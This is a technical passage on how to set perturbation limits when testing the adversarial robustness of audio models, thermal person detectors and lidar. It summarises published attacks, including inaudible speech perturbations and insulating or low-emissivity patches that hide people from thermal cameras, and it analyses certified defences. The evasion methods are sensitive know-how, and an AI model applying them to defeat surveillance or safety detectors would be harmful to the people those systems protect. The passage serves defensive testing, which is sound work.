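The 8/255 budget is also a poor test setting for undefended models. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) tested budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2 on networks that had to identify which of 40 speakers was talking. An iterative L∞ attack with a budget of 0.001 cut one network's accuracy from 100% to 2.2%. At 0.01, none of the five networks scored above 0.2%, so a test at the larger budget of 8/255 could not have ranked them. The single-step FGSM attack was much weaker and left the first network with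 85.6% accuracy even at 0.1, which Joshi and colleagues call very perceptible.

### How attack studies measured size

Early work on audio attacks used a measure taken from work on images. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as sentences of their choice. They measured each perturbation's loudness in decibels by comparing its largest sample with the recording's largest sample. They tried ten target sentences on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. The perturbations averaged −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. Attacks that started from classical music needed louder perturbations, averaging −20 dB.

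These figures are not SNRs. Suppose a speech recording has a peak of 0.5 and an RMS level of 0.1, and the attacker moves every sample by 8/255. The perturbation is 24 dB below the recording's peak, but the SNR is only 10 dB, because speech has brief peaks far above its average level while the perturbation's magnitude is constant. The two measures are easy to confuse. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, describe the 2018 results as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB. When they ran the attack on DeepSpeech2, a later recogniser, they measured an SNR of 27 dB. They consider a perturbation typically hard for a person to notice when the SNR is above 20 to 25 dB.

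An SNR limit can replace a fixed budget. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, required an SNR of at least 27 dB and calculated a separate L∞ limit for each recording:

ε = RMS level × 10^(−27/20) = 0.045 × RMS level

For speech at 0.1 this gives 0.0045, a seventh of 8/255. For speech at 0.01 it gives a seventieth.

Nafez and colleagues studied attacks on private speech recognisers that organisations make by training a public model, such as Whisper, on their own recordings. They computed perturbations on the public model and used them on the private one without querying it. Across three languages and four models, the average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Their defence, which includes training on such perturbations, lowered it to 27.8%. They had to add another training step to resist attackers who know the defence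 and train their own imitation of the private model, which reduced protection against the simpler attack.

Random noise does far less damage, as in the radio tests by Flowers and colleagues. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that random noise at an SNR of 10 dB had little effect on overall word error rates. Relative to the speech, that noise has 50 times the power of a perturbation at 27 dB. The two studies used different test procedures, so the factor of 50 is only a rough guide.

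Unlike human hearing, SNR treats all frequencies alike. A loud sound hides fainter ones close to it in time and pitch, an effect called masking. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used masking to set a separate limit for each frequency band in each short slice of time. Listeners in earlier studies could still hear attacks that met such limits, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered every limit by 12 dB, to a quarter of their original amplitude.

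They attacked four speech denoisers, networks that remove background noise in applications such as video calls. After about an hour of computing per recording, the attack could make all four produce gibberish, even from nearly noise-free speech, although one model's unstable gradients gave it some protection. In a small study covering three of the models, audio and multimedia experts generally could not tell the attacked recordings from the originals.

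A masking limit suits attacks that a listener must not notice. It can't be given as a single number, because it allows a larger perturbation where the recording is louder. Some studies therefore report several measures. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports the SNR along with POLQA and ESTOI, which are automatic measures of speech quality and intelligibility.

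Changes that people barely notice can also have a very low SNR. Delaying a 1 kHz tone by half a millisecond inverts its waveform. The difference between the two versions has twice the amplitude of the tone, which gives an SNR of −6 dB, yet they sound the same. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) presents an attack that alters a network's internal representation of speech, then uses a second network, a vocoder, to turn the result back into sound. An SNR limit may exclude such a recording even though the study's listeners found it similar to the original.

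### Playing the attack through air

Carlini and Wagner fed their altered files directly into the recogniser. According to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted* (2019), earlier attacks had worked through a loudspeaker and microphone, but only with entirely synthetic audio and against older recognisers that did not use neural networks.

Room echoes, equipment and background noise all distort sound. *AS2T* (2022) accounts for this in a speaker-recognition attack by applying several randomly chosen distortions at each step, including noise at a range of SNRs, and averaging the model's loss across them. The perturbation is therefore optimized to work in many conditions.

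Schwarzer and colleagues simulated playback with room impulse responses, recordings of how a room spreads out a single click. Their attacks still succeeded but were much harder to find, because the masking limits now applied to the perturbation after the room had altered it. The simulation applied the same impulse response to the voice and the perturbation, as if the talker and the attacker's loudspeaker were in the same place, but in a real room they would usually be apart.

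The attacker must also know what the person will say and start the playback at the right moment. Schwarzer and colleagues found no inaudible perturbation that worked on many sentences, and perturbations made for one denoiser failed on others. Standard phrases such as evacuation orders would be easier to attack. Adding random noise to the attacked recording gave moderate protection, but an attacker who expected this could adapt. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* calls for more extensive tests with real playback, so results from files and simulations may not predict how well an attack works in a building.

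When an attacker plays the perturbation through a loudspeaker, the SNR also depends on the loudspeaker's distance from the microphone. Suppose speech reaches the microphone at 60 dB SPL (sound pressure level, the usual scale for loudness in air). At an SNR of 27 dB, the perturbation arrives at 33 dB SPL. In open air, sound loses 12 dB between 1 m and 4 m from its source, so a loudspeaker 4 m away needs to produce only 45 dB SPL at 1 m, which almost any loudspeaker can do. This attacker stays at 27 dB to avoid being heard, so in an empty building the supplier would have to derive the limit from the loudspeaker's power and distance instead.

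The frequencies that reach the model also matter. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) reports an attack with an SNR of up to 57.2 dB and a 99.2% error rate. Its perturbation used all frequencies but was strongest between 7 and 8 kHz. A traditional telephone line, which carries almost nothing above 3.4 kHz, would remove that strongest part. An attacker who knew about the line could put the whole perturbation below 3.4 kHz, so a test for a telephone product should restrict the attack to those frequencies.

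### Adding noise in three places

Randomized smoothing certifies a radius in whatever numbers the supplier adds the noise to. An audio classifier offers several choices, because software usually adjusts the volume, cuts the recording to a fixed length and converts it to a spectrogram before the network receives it. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, compared three of them:

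- noise on the waveform, with nothing done to the waveform afterwards
- noise on the log-mel features, which give the logarithm of the sound energy in each of 64 frequency bands for successive slices of time
- noise on the waveform, followed by clipping or another volume adjustment

Park and colleagues used two datasets of real recordings. Speech Commands contains spoken keywords, which the model sorts into 12 classes, and ESC-50 contains environmental sounds. They scaled every recording to the same RMS level, sampled it 16,000 times a second, and cut or padded keywords to one second and environmental sounds to five seconds. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and an α of 0.001.

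To make the radius R easier to interpret, they also expressed it as an SNR, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂/R), where x is the waveform. Here a lower figure means a stronger guarantee, because it covers louder perturbations. With noise of standard deviation σ on the waveform, the results were:

| σ | Median radius, both datasets | Keywords: certified accuracy | Keywords: median SNR | Environmental sounds: certified accuracy | Environmental sounds: median SNR |
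|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

Certified accuracy here counts every correctly labelled recording with a radius above zero, however small.

It would be a strange coincidence for two such different tasks to have the same median radius to four significant figures. The explanation is the ceiling that the number of copies puts on any smoothing certificate. With 10,000 copies and an α of 0.001, a unanimous vote gives

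R = 3.1986σ = 3.1986 × 0.0025 = 0.007996

and the other three medians are also 3.1986σ. If one copy in 10,000 had disagreed, the radius would have been about 0.0078. At least half of the recordings behind each median therefore had unanimous votes, and the median shows only how much noise and how many copies the test used. It can't show which of the two models is more robust.

The 7 dB gap between the datasets comes from the length of the recordings. A waveform with d samples has an L2 size of √d times its RMS level. The published SNRs fit an RMS level of 1, which gives √16,000 = 126.5 for one second and √80,000 = 282.8 for five. Then

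one second: 20·log₁₀(126.5/0.007996) = 83.98 dB

five seconds: 20·log₁₀(282.8/0.007996) = 90.97 dB

and the difference is 10·log₁₀(5) = 6.99 dB. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to different waveform energies, which is correct, but at equal RMS level the energies differ only because one recording is five times as long.

### Clipping, rescaling and spectrograms

Processing after the noise can change what the classifier receives. Park and colleagues measured this by dividing the L2 size of the total change to the waveform by the L2 size of the noise. At a σ of 0.0025, they found:

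| Processing after the noise | Keywords | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Restore the RMS level | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clip samples to between −1 and 1 | 272 | 231 |
| Normalise the peak | 351 | 351 |

Clipping also lowered certified accuracy from 92.25% to 80.05% for keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds.

The large ratios are poor measures of the noise. Almost any recording with an RMS level of 1 has many samples beyond ±1, so clipping at ±1 alters the recording itself. The noise had an RMS level of only 0.0025, and 272 times that is 0.68, about two thirds of the recording's level. If the recordings had an RMS level of 0.1 and a peak of 0.5, clipping would have changed nothing. The peak-normalisation ratio of 351 is harder to explain, because the formula that Park and colleagues print restores the original peak, which should keep the ratio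 near 1. The higher ratio would fit a program that instead scaled each recording to a peak of 1, if the original peaks were about eight times the RMS level.

Their general point holds despite these doubts. A certificate computed with clipping in place is valid, but it applies to the clipping and the network together. Suppliers should therefore compute the certificate with the same clipping, if any, that their product uses.

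Adding noise to the log-mel features instead of the waveform gave a certified radius in feature units. At a σ of 0.02, certified accuracy on environmental sounds was 68.42% with feature noise and 65.53% with waveform noise, a difference within the waveform result's reported spread of ±2.95 points. On keywords, it was 91.59% with feature noise and 92.10% with waveform noise. Even a clear difference would not show which method withstands more added sound, because a radius in feature units does not correspond to a fixed sound level. The features are logarithmic, so a faint sound changes them greatly in a silent moment and hardly at all in a loud one. A requirement about sound played through loudspeakers therefore needs a certificate for the waveform.

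### Certified levels and working attacks

The strongest median certificate in these tests covers perturbations at an SNR of 65.9 dB or higher. The attacks by Olivier and Raj and by Nafez and colleagues worked at 27 dB. On a one-second recording with an RMS level of 1, a 27 dB perturbation has an L2 size of 5.65, or 88 times the certified radius of 0.064. Even the speaker-recognition attack, at 57.2 dB, used a perturbation 2.7 times the certified radius. These attacks targeted other models, so the keyword model might withstand them all, but the certificates don't guarantee that it would.

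Park and colleagues set this level themselves by choosing the noise. Their loudest noise was 34 dB below the recording, and certified accuracy on keywords had barely changed by then, so larger radii were probably available. Whenever the vote is unanimous, the certified SNR is

SNR of the added noise + 20·log₁₀(√d / 3.2)

which adds 32 dB for a one-second recording and 39 dB for five seconds. To certify 27 dB on a one-second recording, the added noise would need an SNR of −5 dB, which makes it louder than the speech. Using a million copies instead of 10,000 would raise this only to about −2 dB.

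Some speech models can work in noise that loud. Joshi and colleagues trained a speaker-recognition network with random noise, then added noise with a σ of 0.4 to each test recording. That noise is 12 dB louder than speech with an RMS level of 0.1, but the network still identified 92.5% of the recordings correctly from a single noisy copy. At that speech level and the recordings' average length of 3.7 seconds, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would certify an SNR of about 26 dB, close to the level of the working attacks. They didn't calculate certificates, and the average accuracy doesn't show how many recordings would get a unanimous vote. Still, the result suggests that the gap of nearly 40 dB is not a fundamental limit of smoothing.

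### Certificates for transcripts and speakers

Smoothing is harder to apply to speech recognition because the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. They instead used 16 copies and combined the transcripts with ROVER, a program that aligns them and chooses each word by vote. With extra training on noisy speech, the defended DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 12% at a σ of 0.02, compared with 9.7% for the original model without noise.

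With the defence, an attacker who wanted the system to output a chosen sentence needed a perturbation at an SNR of 8 dB, which people can easily hear, instead of 27 dB. The attackers knew about the defence and averaged their gradients over 16 noisy runs, so hidden gradients alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. The result comes from a 2021 test on 100 recordings, and a later attack could do better.

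Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee based on whether a transcript's word error rate, compared with a reference sentence, is below a chosen value k. If a noisy copy passes this test with probability at least p, and p is above one half, it will still pass more than half the time after any perturbation with an L2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p). If k is 20%, σ is 0.02 and p is 0.890, that limit is 0.0245, which corresponds to an SNR of 64 dB for ten seconds of speech at an RMS level of 0.1.

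This guarantee applies to individual noisy transcripts, so it does not directly cover the sentence ROVER assembles from them. Calculating the guarantee with useful confidence takes thousands of runs per recording, which Olivier and Raj considered impractical for large recognisers.

Speaker identification has a simpler output. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, worked with networks that turn a recording into a vector of length 1. The system stores an average vector for each enrolled speaker and assigns a new recording to the nearest one. Their method averages the vectors of many noisy copies to get g. If c₁ is the nearest speaker's vector and c₂ the second nearest, then

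φ = 1/2 + g·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂)

R = σΦ⁻¹(φ)

In practice, the calculation uses a lower bound on φ, but the formula would keep radii small even without sampling error. If g matches c₁ exactly and c₂ is at right angles to it, φ is 0.854 and R is 1.05σ, a third of the radius that a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would give. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary voting gives larger radii, but their method also works when the network outputs only vectors and no class probabilities.

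Korzh and colleagues tested the certification method on VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from thousands of people, using 1,118 enrolled speakers and three-second recordings. Certified radii reached about 0.004 with σ = 0.01 and about 0.015 with σ = 0.05. For speech with an RMS level of 0.1, these radii correspond to SNRs of about 75 and 63 dB. The networks withstood much larger perturbations in attack tests, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks exist.

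These certificates are less certain than the α of 0.001 suggests, because the method estimates a distance to every enrolled speaker and each estimate may fail with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the overall error probability for K speakers as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), which is 67% for 1,118 speakers. The true error rate is probably far lower because the estimates are cautious, but guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would require an α of about one in a million, and roughly twice as many noisy copies for the same precision.

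Longer recordings improved certified accuracy at a given radius, up to a certain length. But the same radius allows a smaller perturbation relative to the signal when the recording is longer, so the corresponding SNR is 3.7 dB higher at seven seconds than at three.

The certificates also do not cover the main risks to a voice lock. The method cannot directly certify speaker verification, which checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. It does not cover deepfakes, since a synthetic voice is not a small change to a genuine recording. A certificate for one recording does not extend to another recording of the same person.

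### What an audio limit has to state

For a device that responds to a spoken keyword, a usable requirement might read:

"The model shall recognise the keyword in any one-second recording when a perturbation between 100 Hz and 7 kHz reaches the microphone at an SNR of 27 dB or higher. The tester shall measure the SNR over that second, before automatic gain control, with speech at 50 to 70 dB SPL. The perturbation shall come from a loudspeaker at least 2 m away, in rooms with a reverberation time of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The model shall ignore any sound below 30 dB SPL."

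The numbers are invented, but omitting any of these conditions would change the test. A constant gain leaves the SNR unchanged but rescales an L∞ budget or a certified radius, so a requirement that uses either must specify whether it applies before or after the gain. The product calculates its gain from the attacked recording, and the tester should let it do so.

The duration matters because an attacker can concentrate a perturbation in time. If the SNR is 27 dB over five seconds of steady speech, an attacker could lower it to 20 dB during the one second that contains the keyword by putting all the perturbation's energy there. The frequency range should match the range that the microphone and software pass to the model. Reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, describes the echoes. The loudspeaker's distance determines how much power the attacker needs.

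The last sentence of the requirement covers silence. When nobody is speaking, the signal has almost no power, so an SNR limit allows almost no perturbation and the test would miss an attacker who triggers the device in an empty room. A limit in dB SPL still works in silence. The supplier would have to show compliance with the 27 dB clause mainly by searching for attacks through the whole signal chain, because the strongest median certificate from Park and colleagues reaches only 66 dB.

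## Thermal cameras: pixel values, temperature and emissivity

Thermal cameras, like many audio devices, adjust their gain automatically, so the same grey level can represent 20 °C in one frame and 35 °C in the next. A perturbation limit set in grey levels therefore does not correspond to a fixed temperature difference.

### From radiation to an image

Every object above absolute zero emits infrared radiation, and the amount depends on its temperature and emissivity. Emissivity is the radiation a surface emits divided by what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. Skin and most fabrics have an emissivity close to 1, while that of polished metal is close to 0. Polished metal mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings, so in a cool room a sheet of foil at 30 °C looks colder than skin at 30 °C. Thermal cameras usually detect wavelengths of 3–5 µm and 8–14 µm, according to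 the review *Optical Spectroscopic Imaging for Early Detection of Salinity Stress in Plants* (2025).

Many cameras use microbolometers, tiny resistors whose resistance changes as radiation warms them. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*, give the change as

ΔR = βRαΦ / G

where R is the resistance, β is its sensitivity to temperature, αΦ is the radiant power the resistor absorbs, and G describes how easily heat leaks away from it. A circuit turns each reading into a raw count, often a 14-bit number from 0 to 16,383. The camera then applies non-uniformity correction, which compensates for differences between the resistors.

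A thermal camera's noise-equivalent temperature difference (NETD) is the temperature change that alters a reading by as much as random noise does. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an NETD below 60 millikelvin (0.06 K) for the FLIR Tau2. FLIR used this camera to record FLIR ADAS, a dataset of street scenes that many thermal studies use.

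Automatic gain control (AGC) converts the raw counts into an 8-bit image. The simplest version stretches each frame between its lowest and highest counts:

grey level = 255 × (count − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A single faulty pixel can distort this scale. *On RGB-TIR Stereo Calibration under Extreme Resolution Asymmetry* (2026) therefore uses the 1st and 99th percentiles as the ends of the range. Other software applies a non-linear curve to increase local contrast, which also tends to amplify noise, according to *Thermal Chameleon* (2024). Engineers usually can't recover the raw counts from an enhanced image. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) reports that automatic detection and tracking systems use the raw output, but many public datasets contain 8-bit images.

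### Eight grey levels in kelvin

Under linear scaling, a grey level n corresponds to a temperature of

T = T_min + n × (T_max − T_min) / 255

*PDIWS* (2023), a set of thermal images of intruders, uses this formula to paste people into scenes with a different temperature range. It treats counts as proportional to temperature, which is a fair approximation over a narrow range. A change of eight levels is therefore 8/255 of the scene's temperature range:

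| Temperature range of the scene | Eight grey levels | Eight levels as a multiple of 60 mK noise | Effect of a patch 5 K cooler than its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 K | 0.31 K | 5 | 128 levels |
| 20 K | 0.63 K | 10 | 64 levels |
| 60 K | 1.9 K | 31 | 21 levels |
| 120 K | 3.8 K | 63 | 11 levels |

A supplier who tests 8-bit images at 8/255 may apply a different temperature limit to each image. To test a fixed limit of 1 K, the supplier would have to allow about 26 levels in the 10 K scene and 4 in the 60 K scene.

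Raw counts avoid this problem if the camera's manual documents their temperature scale. *Thermal-NeRF* (2024) converts a count p to a temperature with T = p/k + b, where k and b are constants supplied for the camera. If k is 25 counts per kelvin, one count is 0.04 K and eight counts are 0.32 K in every scene.

Copying the fraction 8/255 instead of the number 8 gives a much larger limit. On a 14-bit scale, 8/255 of the range is 514 counts, or 20.6 K. A pedestrian differs from many backgrounds by less than this, so an attacker with that budget could erase the pedestrian from the image.

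### One hot object changes the whole image

Das and colleagues describe how hot objects that enter the view cause AGC to darken everything else. Suppose a scene ranges from 10 to 40 °C, with a pedestrian's clothing at 28 °C in front of a wall at 18 °C. Then an exhaust pipe at 90 °C comes into view:

| | Clothing | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 153 | 68 | 85 levels |
| After | 57 | 26 | 32 levels |

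The clothing changes by 96 grey levels, 12 times the common image budget, although its temperature stays the same. An attacker could use this effect without touching the pedestrian or covering any part of them in the image.

Percentile scaling reduces the effect of small hot objects on the scale. In a 640 by 512 image, the top 1% contains 3,277 pixels, about the area of a square 57 pixels wide. A hot object smaller than that has little effect if few other pixels are as hot, but a larger one can still stretch the scale.

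An engineer can also turn AGC off and fix the temperature range, but Das and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the environment in advance. A range wide enough to include every engine and fire leaves fewer grey levels for people. Das and colleagues' method tracks points across video frames to estimate each frame's gain and offset, so that software can undo AGC's changes.

The tester should add the hot object to the raw counts before preprocessing (here, AGC), as with the tone in the hospital example.

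### Training a thermal detector at 8/255

In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the usual 8/255 L∞ budget to thermal object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rises with the number of objects found and falls with false detections. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

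Their training method uses the fact that some kinds of object are usually warmer than others. It compares the order of average grey levels in the detector's predicted boxes with the order in the true boxes, and uses the result to weight each image in training. Comparing the order makes sense for thermal images because linear AGC changes the grey levels without changing which object is brighter.

On FLIR ADAS, a 10-step PGD attack reduced an ordinary YOLOv8 detector's mAP from 68.7% to 7.9%. With the new method added to an earlier defence, YOLOv8 scored 63.6% mAP on unaltered images and 52.9% under the same attack.

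Zhao and colleagues then simulated an insulating patch on pedestrians in FLIR ADAS images, using only pedestrians whom the detector had found with high confidence. The patch hid 65.6% of them from the best model and about 71% from the model with only the earlier defence. A detector that keeps most of its accuracy at 8/255 can therefore still miss about two-thirds of these pedestrians when a patch is added.

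### Cold patches, clothing and switchable surfaces

Physical attacks on thermal detectors began with added heat. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues used a board of small bulbs to hide people from the detector YOLOv3. In 2022 they made insulating clothing with a pattern like a QR code, which worked from several angles, and in 2023 they made clothing with electric heaters. Other groups used warming and cooling pastes, or insulating patches that also fooled vehicle detectors.

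Three studies from 2026 tested newer designs on people:

| Study | Design | Detector | Distance | Attack success rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse* | One pattern of cold patches for all wearers | YOLOv3 | 4.8–8.4 m | 92.6% | Patches at about 24 °C |
| Zhu and colleagues | Coat with hidden insulating patches | YOLOv9 | 3, 5 and 7 m | 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors | Patches cooler than the clothing around them |
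| Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn* | Fixed low-emissivity patches | YOLOv5 | 2–8 m in the main distance test | 94.5% indoors, 82.4% in fields, 52.8% in a city | Lower apparent temperature |
| Chen and colleagues | Surface with switchable emissivity | YOLOv5 | Some tests beyond 15 m | 82.4% in fields, 56.3% in a city | 2–3 K contrast |

These success rates are not directly comparable because the testers chose different confidence thresholds. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and a person counts as undetected if the score is below the threshold, so a higher threshold makes an attack look more successful. Hu and colleagues used 0.5, Zhu and colleagues used 0.7, and Chen and colleagues used 0.3.

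Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with people who are not trying to evade detection. Indoors, the detector missed 7.1% of people in ordinary clothing and 26.5% of those wearing randomly placed patches. Most of the coat's 80.1% success rate therefore came from how the patches were arranged, not from insulation alone. At 5 m, the success rate stayed above 77% from every viewing angle, but it fell to 60.8% when standing wearers crossed their arms over the pattern.

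A universal pattern is a greater practical threat because the attacker doesn't need to design a new one for each person or pose. Against a single detector, Hu and colleagues report success rates of 100% from 4.8 to 6 m, about 97% at around 7 m and 85.3% at 8.4 m. Success varies between detectors, so a supplier can't assume that another detector's result applies to its own. In digital tests on FLIR images, with a separate universal pattern for each of nine detectors, success ranged from 20.2% against DETR to 89.9% against Faster R-CNN.

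Chen and colleagues' switchable surface lets the attacker change its pattern to suit the background. In fields, the matching pattern succeeded in 82.4% of cases and the city pattern in 68.6%. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for switchable patches, but the highest figure for the electronic surface in the results table is 82.35%. The fixed foil patches did better than the electronic surface when their pattern matched the scene, reaching 91.2% in fields and 80.4% in the city.

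Training on attacked images can lower the attack's success rate, but the reduction varied between studies. Hu and colleagues reduced the success rate against YOLOv3 on another dataset from 86.2% to 28.2%, or 36.9% after the attacker redesigned the pattern. Zhu and colleagues reduced theirs only from 86.4% to 75.1%. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues used five attacked images for every ordinary one, while Zhu and colleagues used one for every nine. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of images with random patches to 20% or 30%, average precision on ordinary images fell by more than 10%.

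### What heat and distance prevent

An attacker who edits a file can set each pixel separately, but on a physical surface heat spreads between neighbouring areas, which blurs fine patterns and weakens the contrast of heated ones. Chen and colleagues add that moving air carries heat away and that heaters drain their batteries. Low-emissivity surfaces keep sharper edges, but each area can usually have only two or three states.

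An insulating patch on a warm body cools only towards the temperature of the surrounding air, which limits the contrast it can produce. With clothing at 28 °C and air at 15 °C, insulation alone can produce a contrast of at most about 13 K. On a hot day, the contrast nearly disappears. Zhu and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the lower success rate outdoors, where patches can approach body temperature when the air is above about 30 °C. A pre-cooled patch avoids this limit until it warms up, and Hu and colleagues' patches stayed near 24 °C for up to 10 hours.

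The contrast from an emissivity change depends on what the surface reflects. For an opaque surface at temperature T with emissivity e, in surroundings at temperature T_s, a rough formula for the apparent temperature T_a is

T_a⁴ = eT⁴ + (1 − e)T_s⁴

with all temperatures in kelvin. The surface made by Chen and colleagues can change its emissivity by 0.32. Suppose its emissivity falls from 1.00 to 0.68 while its temperature stays at 30 °C. In a room at 22 °C, it appears to cool by 2.5 K, which fits the 2–3 K they measured. If it reflected a clear sky with an apparent temperature of −20 °C, the change would be about 13 K. In surroundings at 30 °C, it would be zero. A contrast limit measured indoors could therefore be far too low for a product that works outdoors.

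Thermal cameras capture less fine detail at greater distances. A camera with 640 pixels across a 45° view covers about 1 cm per pixel at 8 m and 6.5 cm at 50 m, so a patch 6 cm wide spans nearly six pixels at 8 m and less than one at 50 m. The lens and sensor blur the image further, and *TIRMamba* (2026) describes the boundaries in thermal images as weak and wide. The success of the coat tested by Zhu and colleagues dropped quickly beyond 8 m. This distance depends on the lens, so an attack could work further away from a camera with a narrower view.

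### Three candidate limits

An L∞ pixel budget large enough to allow these patches makes the test impossible to pass. Suppose a scene spans 20 K and a person is 10 K warmer than the background, a difference of about 128 grey levels. A patch 5 K cooler than the clothing requires a budget of 64 levels. With that budget, an attacker could also darken the whole person by 64 levels and brighten the whole background by 64, leaving no contrast between them for a detector to use.

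The common 8/255 budget has the opposite problem of excluding the patch, except on a camera with a wide fixed range. With a 120 K range, the 2.5 K contrast from the switchable surface is only about five levels, so an 8/255 test would include it.

**A patch-area limit** leaves most of the image unchanged and lets the attacker choose any values inside the patch. Chen and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose from 46.8% to 89.4% when they increased the patch's relative size from 0.18 to 0.28. The limit should be a share of the visible body or an area in square metres rather than a pixel count, because the same patch covers a quarter as many pixels at twice the distance.

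Total patch area alone is a poor measure of the threat. In digital tests by Zhu and colleagues, six patches 6 cm wide covered 216 cm² and hid 22.4% of people, while 36 patches 2 cm wide covered 144 cm² and hid 51.3%. With 6 cm patches, success peaked at 86.4% for 36 patches and fell to 83.7% for 60, so a tester who tries only the largest permitted area could miss a stronger attack.

A limit on patch area also allows a patch at 500 °C or a pattern too fine for any fabric to hold, so a product could fail the test because of attacks that nobody could carry out.

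**A combined limit on area, temperature contrast and spatial detail** excludes those cases. For example, the limit might let an attacker cover up to 10% of the visible body with patches up to 8 K warmer or cooler than the clothing, with no feature narrower than 4 cm. These numbers are invented, but an engineer could derive real ones from the body's size, the local climate and the available materials. On a visible area of 0.6 m², the attacker would have about 375 squares to choose from, each 4 cm wide. The same person might cover 16,000 pixels in a close image, and an L∞ attacker could change each pixel separately.

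Experiments on grey level support a separate limit on contrast, though their results differ on how much contrast matters. Patches tested by Chen and colleagues hid 82.4% of people at the darkest level, but only 34.8% when their grey level nearly matched the background. In tests by Hu and colleagues, success fell only from 62.4% at the darkest level to 51.6% at the brightest, and not steadily. A tester should therefore try weak contrasts as well as the maximum.

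| Limit | Unrealistic changes it allows | Realistic attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ pixel budget | Separate changes to every pixel | Patches with strong contrast |
| Patch area | Any temperature and very fine patterns | Hot objects that rescale the rest of the image |
| Area, contrast and detail | Some patterns that are difficult to make | Materials or weather outside the assumed range |

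The combined limit describes these attackers best, but it takes more work to test. The tester has to know the clothing temperature, add the patch in kelvin before AGC, and model how the lens blurs it. Hot objects elsewhere in the scene need their own limit on size and temperature, because they change pixel values far beyond their own edges.

### Where a small pixel budget still works

Sensor noise changes every pixel by a small amount, so an L∞ limit can bound it. Six standard deviations is a reasonable limit for a 640 by 512 image, which has 327,680 pixels. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, about one frame in 1,500 will contain a pixel outside that limit. For a camera with an NETD of 60 mK, six standard deviations is 0.36 K, which is 9.2 grey levels in a scene spanning 10 K and 1.5 in a scene spanning 60 K. A limit of 8/255 is therefore slightly too small for the first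 scene and more than five times too large for the second.

A test with random noise should use the same conversion. Zhao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 6, which they describe as strong. If that figure is in grey levels, it equals 0.24 K in a scene spanning 10 K and 1.4 K in a scene spanning 60 K. These are four times and more than 23 times the Tau2's noise, respectively.

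Calibration drift is another small change. *StarDICE IV* (2025), an astronomy study that uses a Tau2, explains that such cameras lack thermal stabilisation and need calibration for several temperature effects. Frame-by-frame AGC removes drift that shifts every count equally, but not uneven drift, which Das and colleagues attribute partly to the camera heating its own sensor. A supplier can measure the largest uneven error between calibrations and use it as an L∞ limit in kelvin.

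For digital tampering, the perturbation budget can again come from a monitor's alarm threshold, in this case a monitor that compares the image with one from a second thermal camera. The threshold should apply to raw counts or temperatures, because two cameras with separate automatic gain control (AGC) could assign different grey levels to the same object.

Certified results for thermal images are hard to find. Thermal studies usually measure accuracy under attacks or changed conditions, as *WiSE-OD* (2025) does for infrared detectors tested on images unlike their training images. Randomized smoothing with L2 noise would work poorly against physical patches. A 1,000-pixel patch that is 5 K cooler than the clothing has an L2 size of 5 × √1,000 = 158 K. With 10,000 noisy copies and an α of 0.001, certifying that radius requires noise of at least 49 K per pixel, about five times the 10 K difference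 between the person and the background. A model could still find a large warm area by averaging thousands of pixels, but it would probably lose the outline that distinguishes a person from a warm engine.

A certificate for sensor noise looks more achievable. In the 60 K scene, the allowance of 1.5 levels is within the perturbation limit of 2/255, at which Kaulen certified 60–66% of CIFAR-10 images. Those images were only 32 pixels wide and each contained one object, so a thermal product would match these conditions most closely if it classified small crops instead of searching a whole street scene.

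## Lidar: moved, added and missing points

A lidar frame has no fixed list of values for a perturbation budget to limit. It is a point cloud built from laser reflections, and the points form an unordered set, so listing them in a different order describes the same scene. The number of points also varies from frame to frame, because a pulse that hits nothing within range produces no point.

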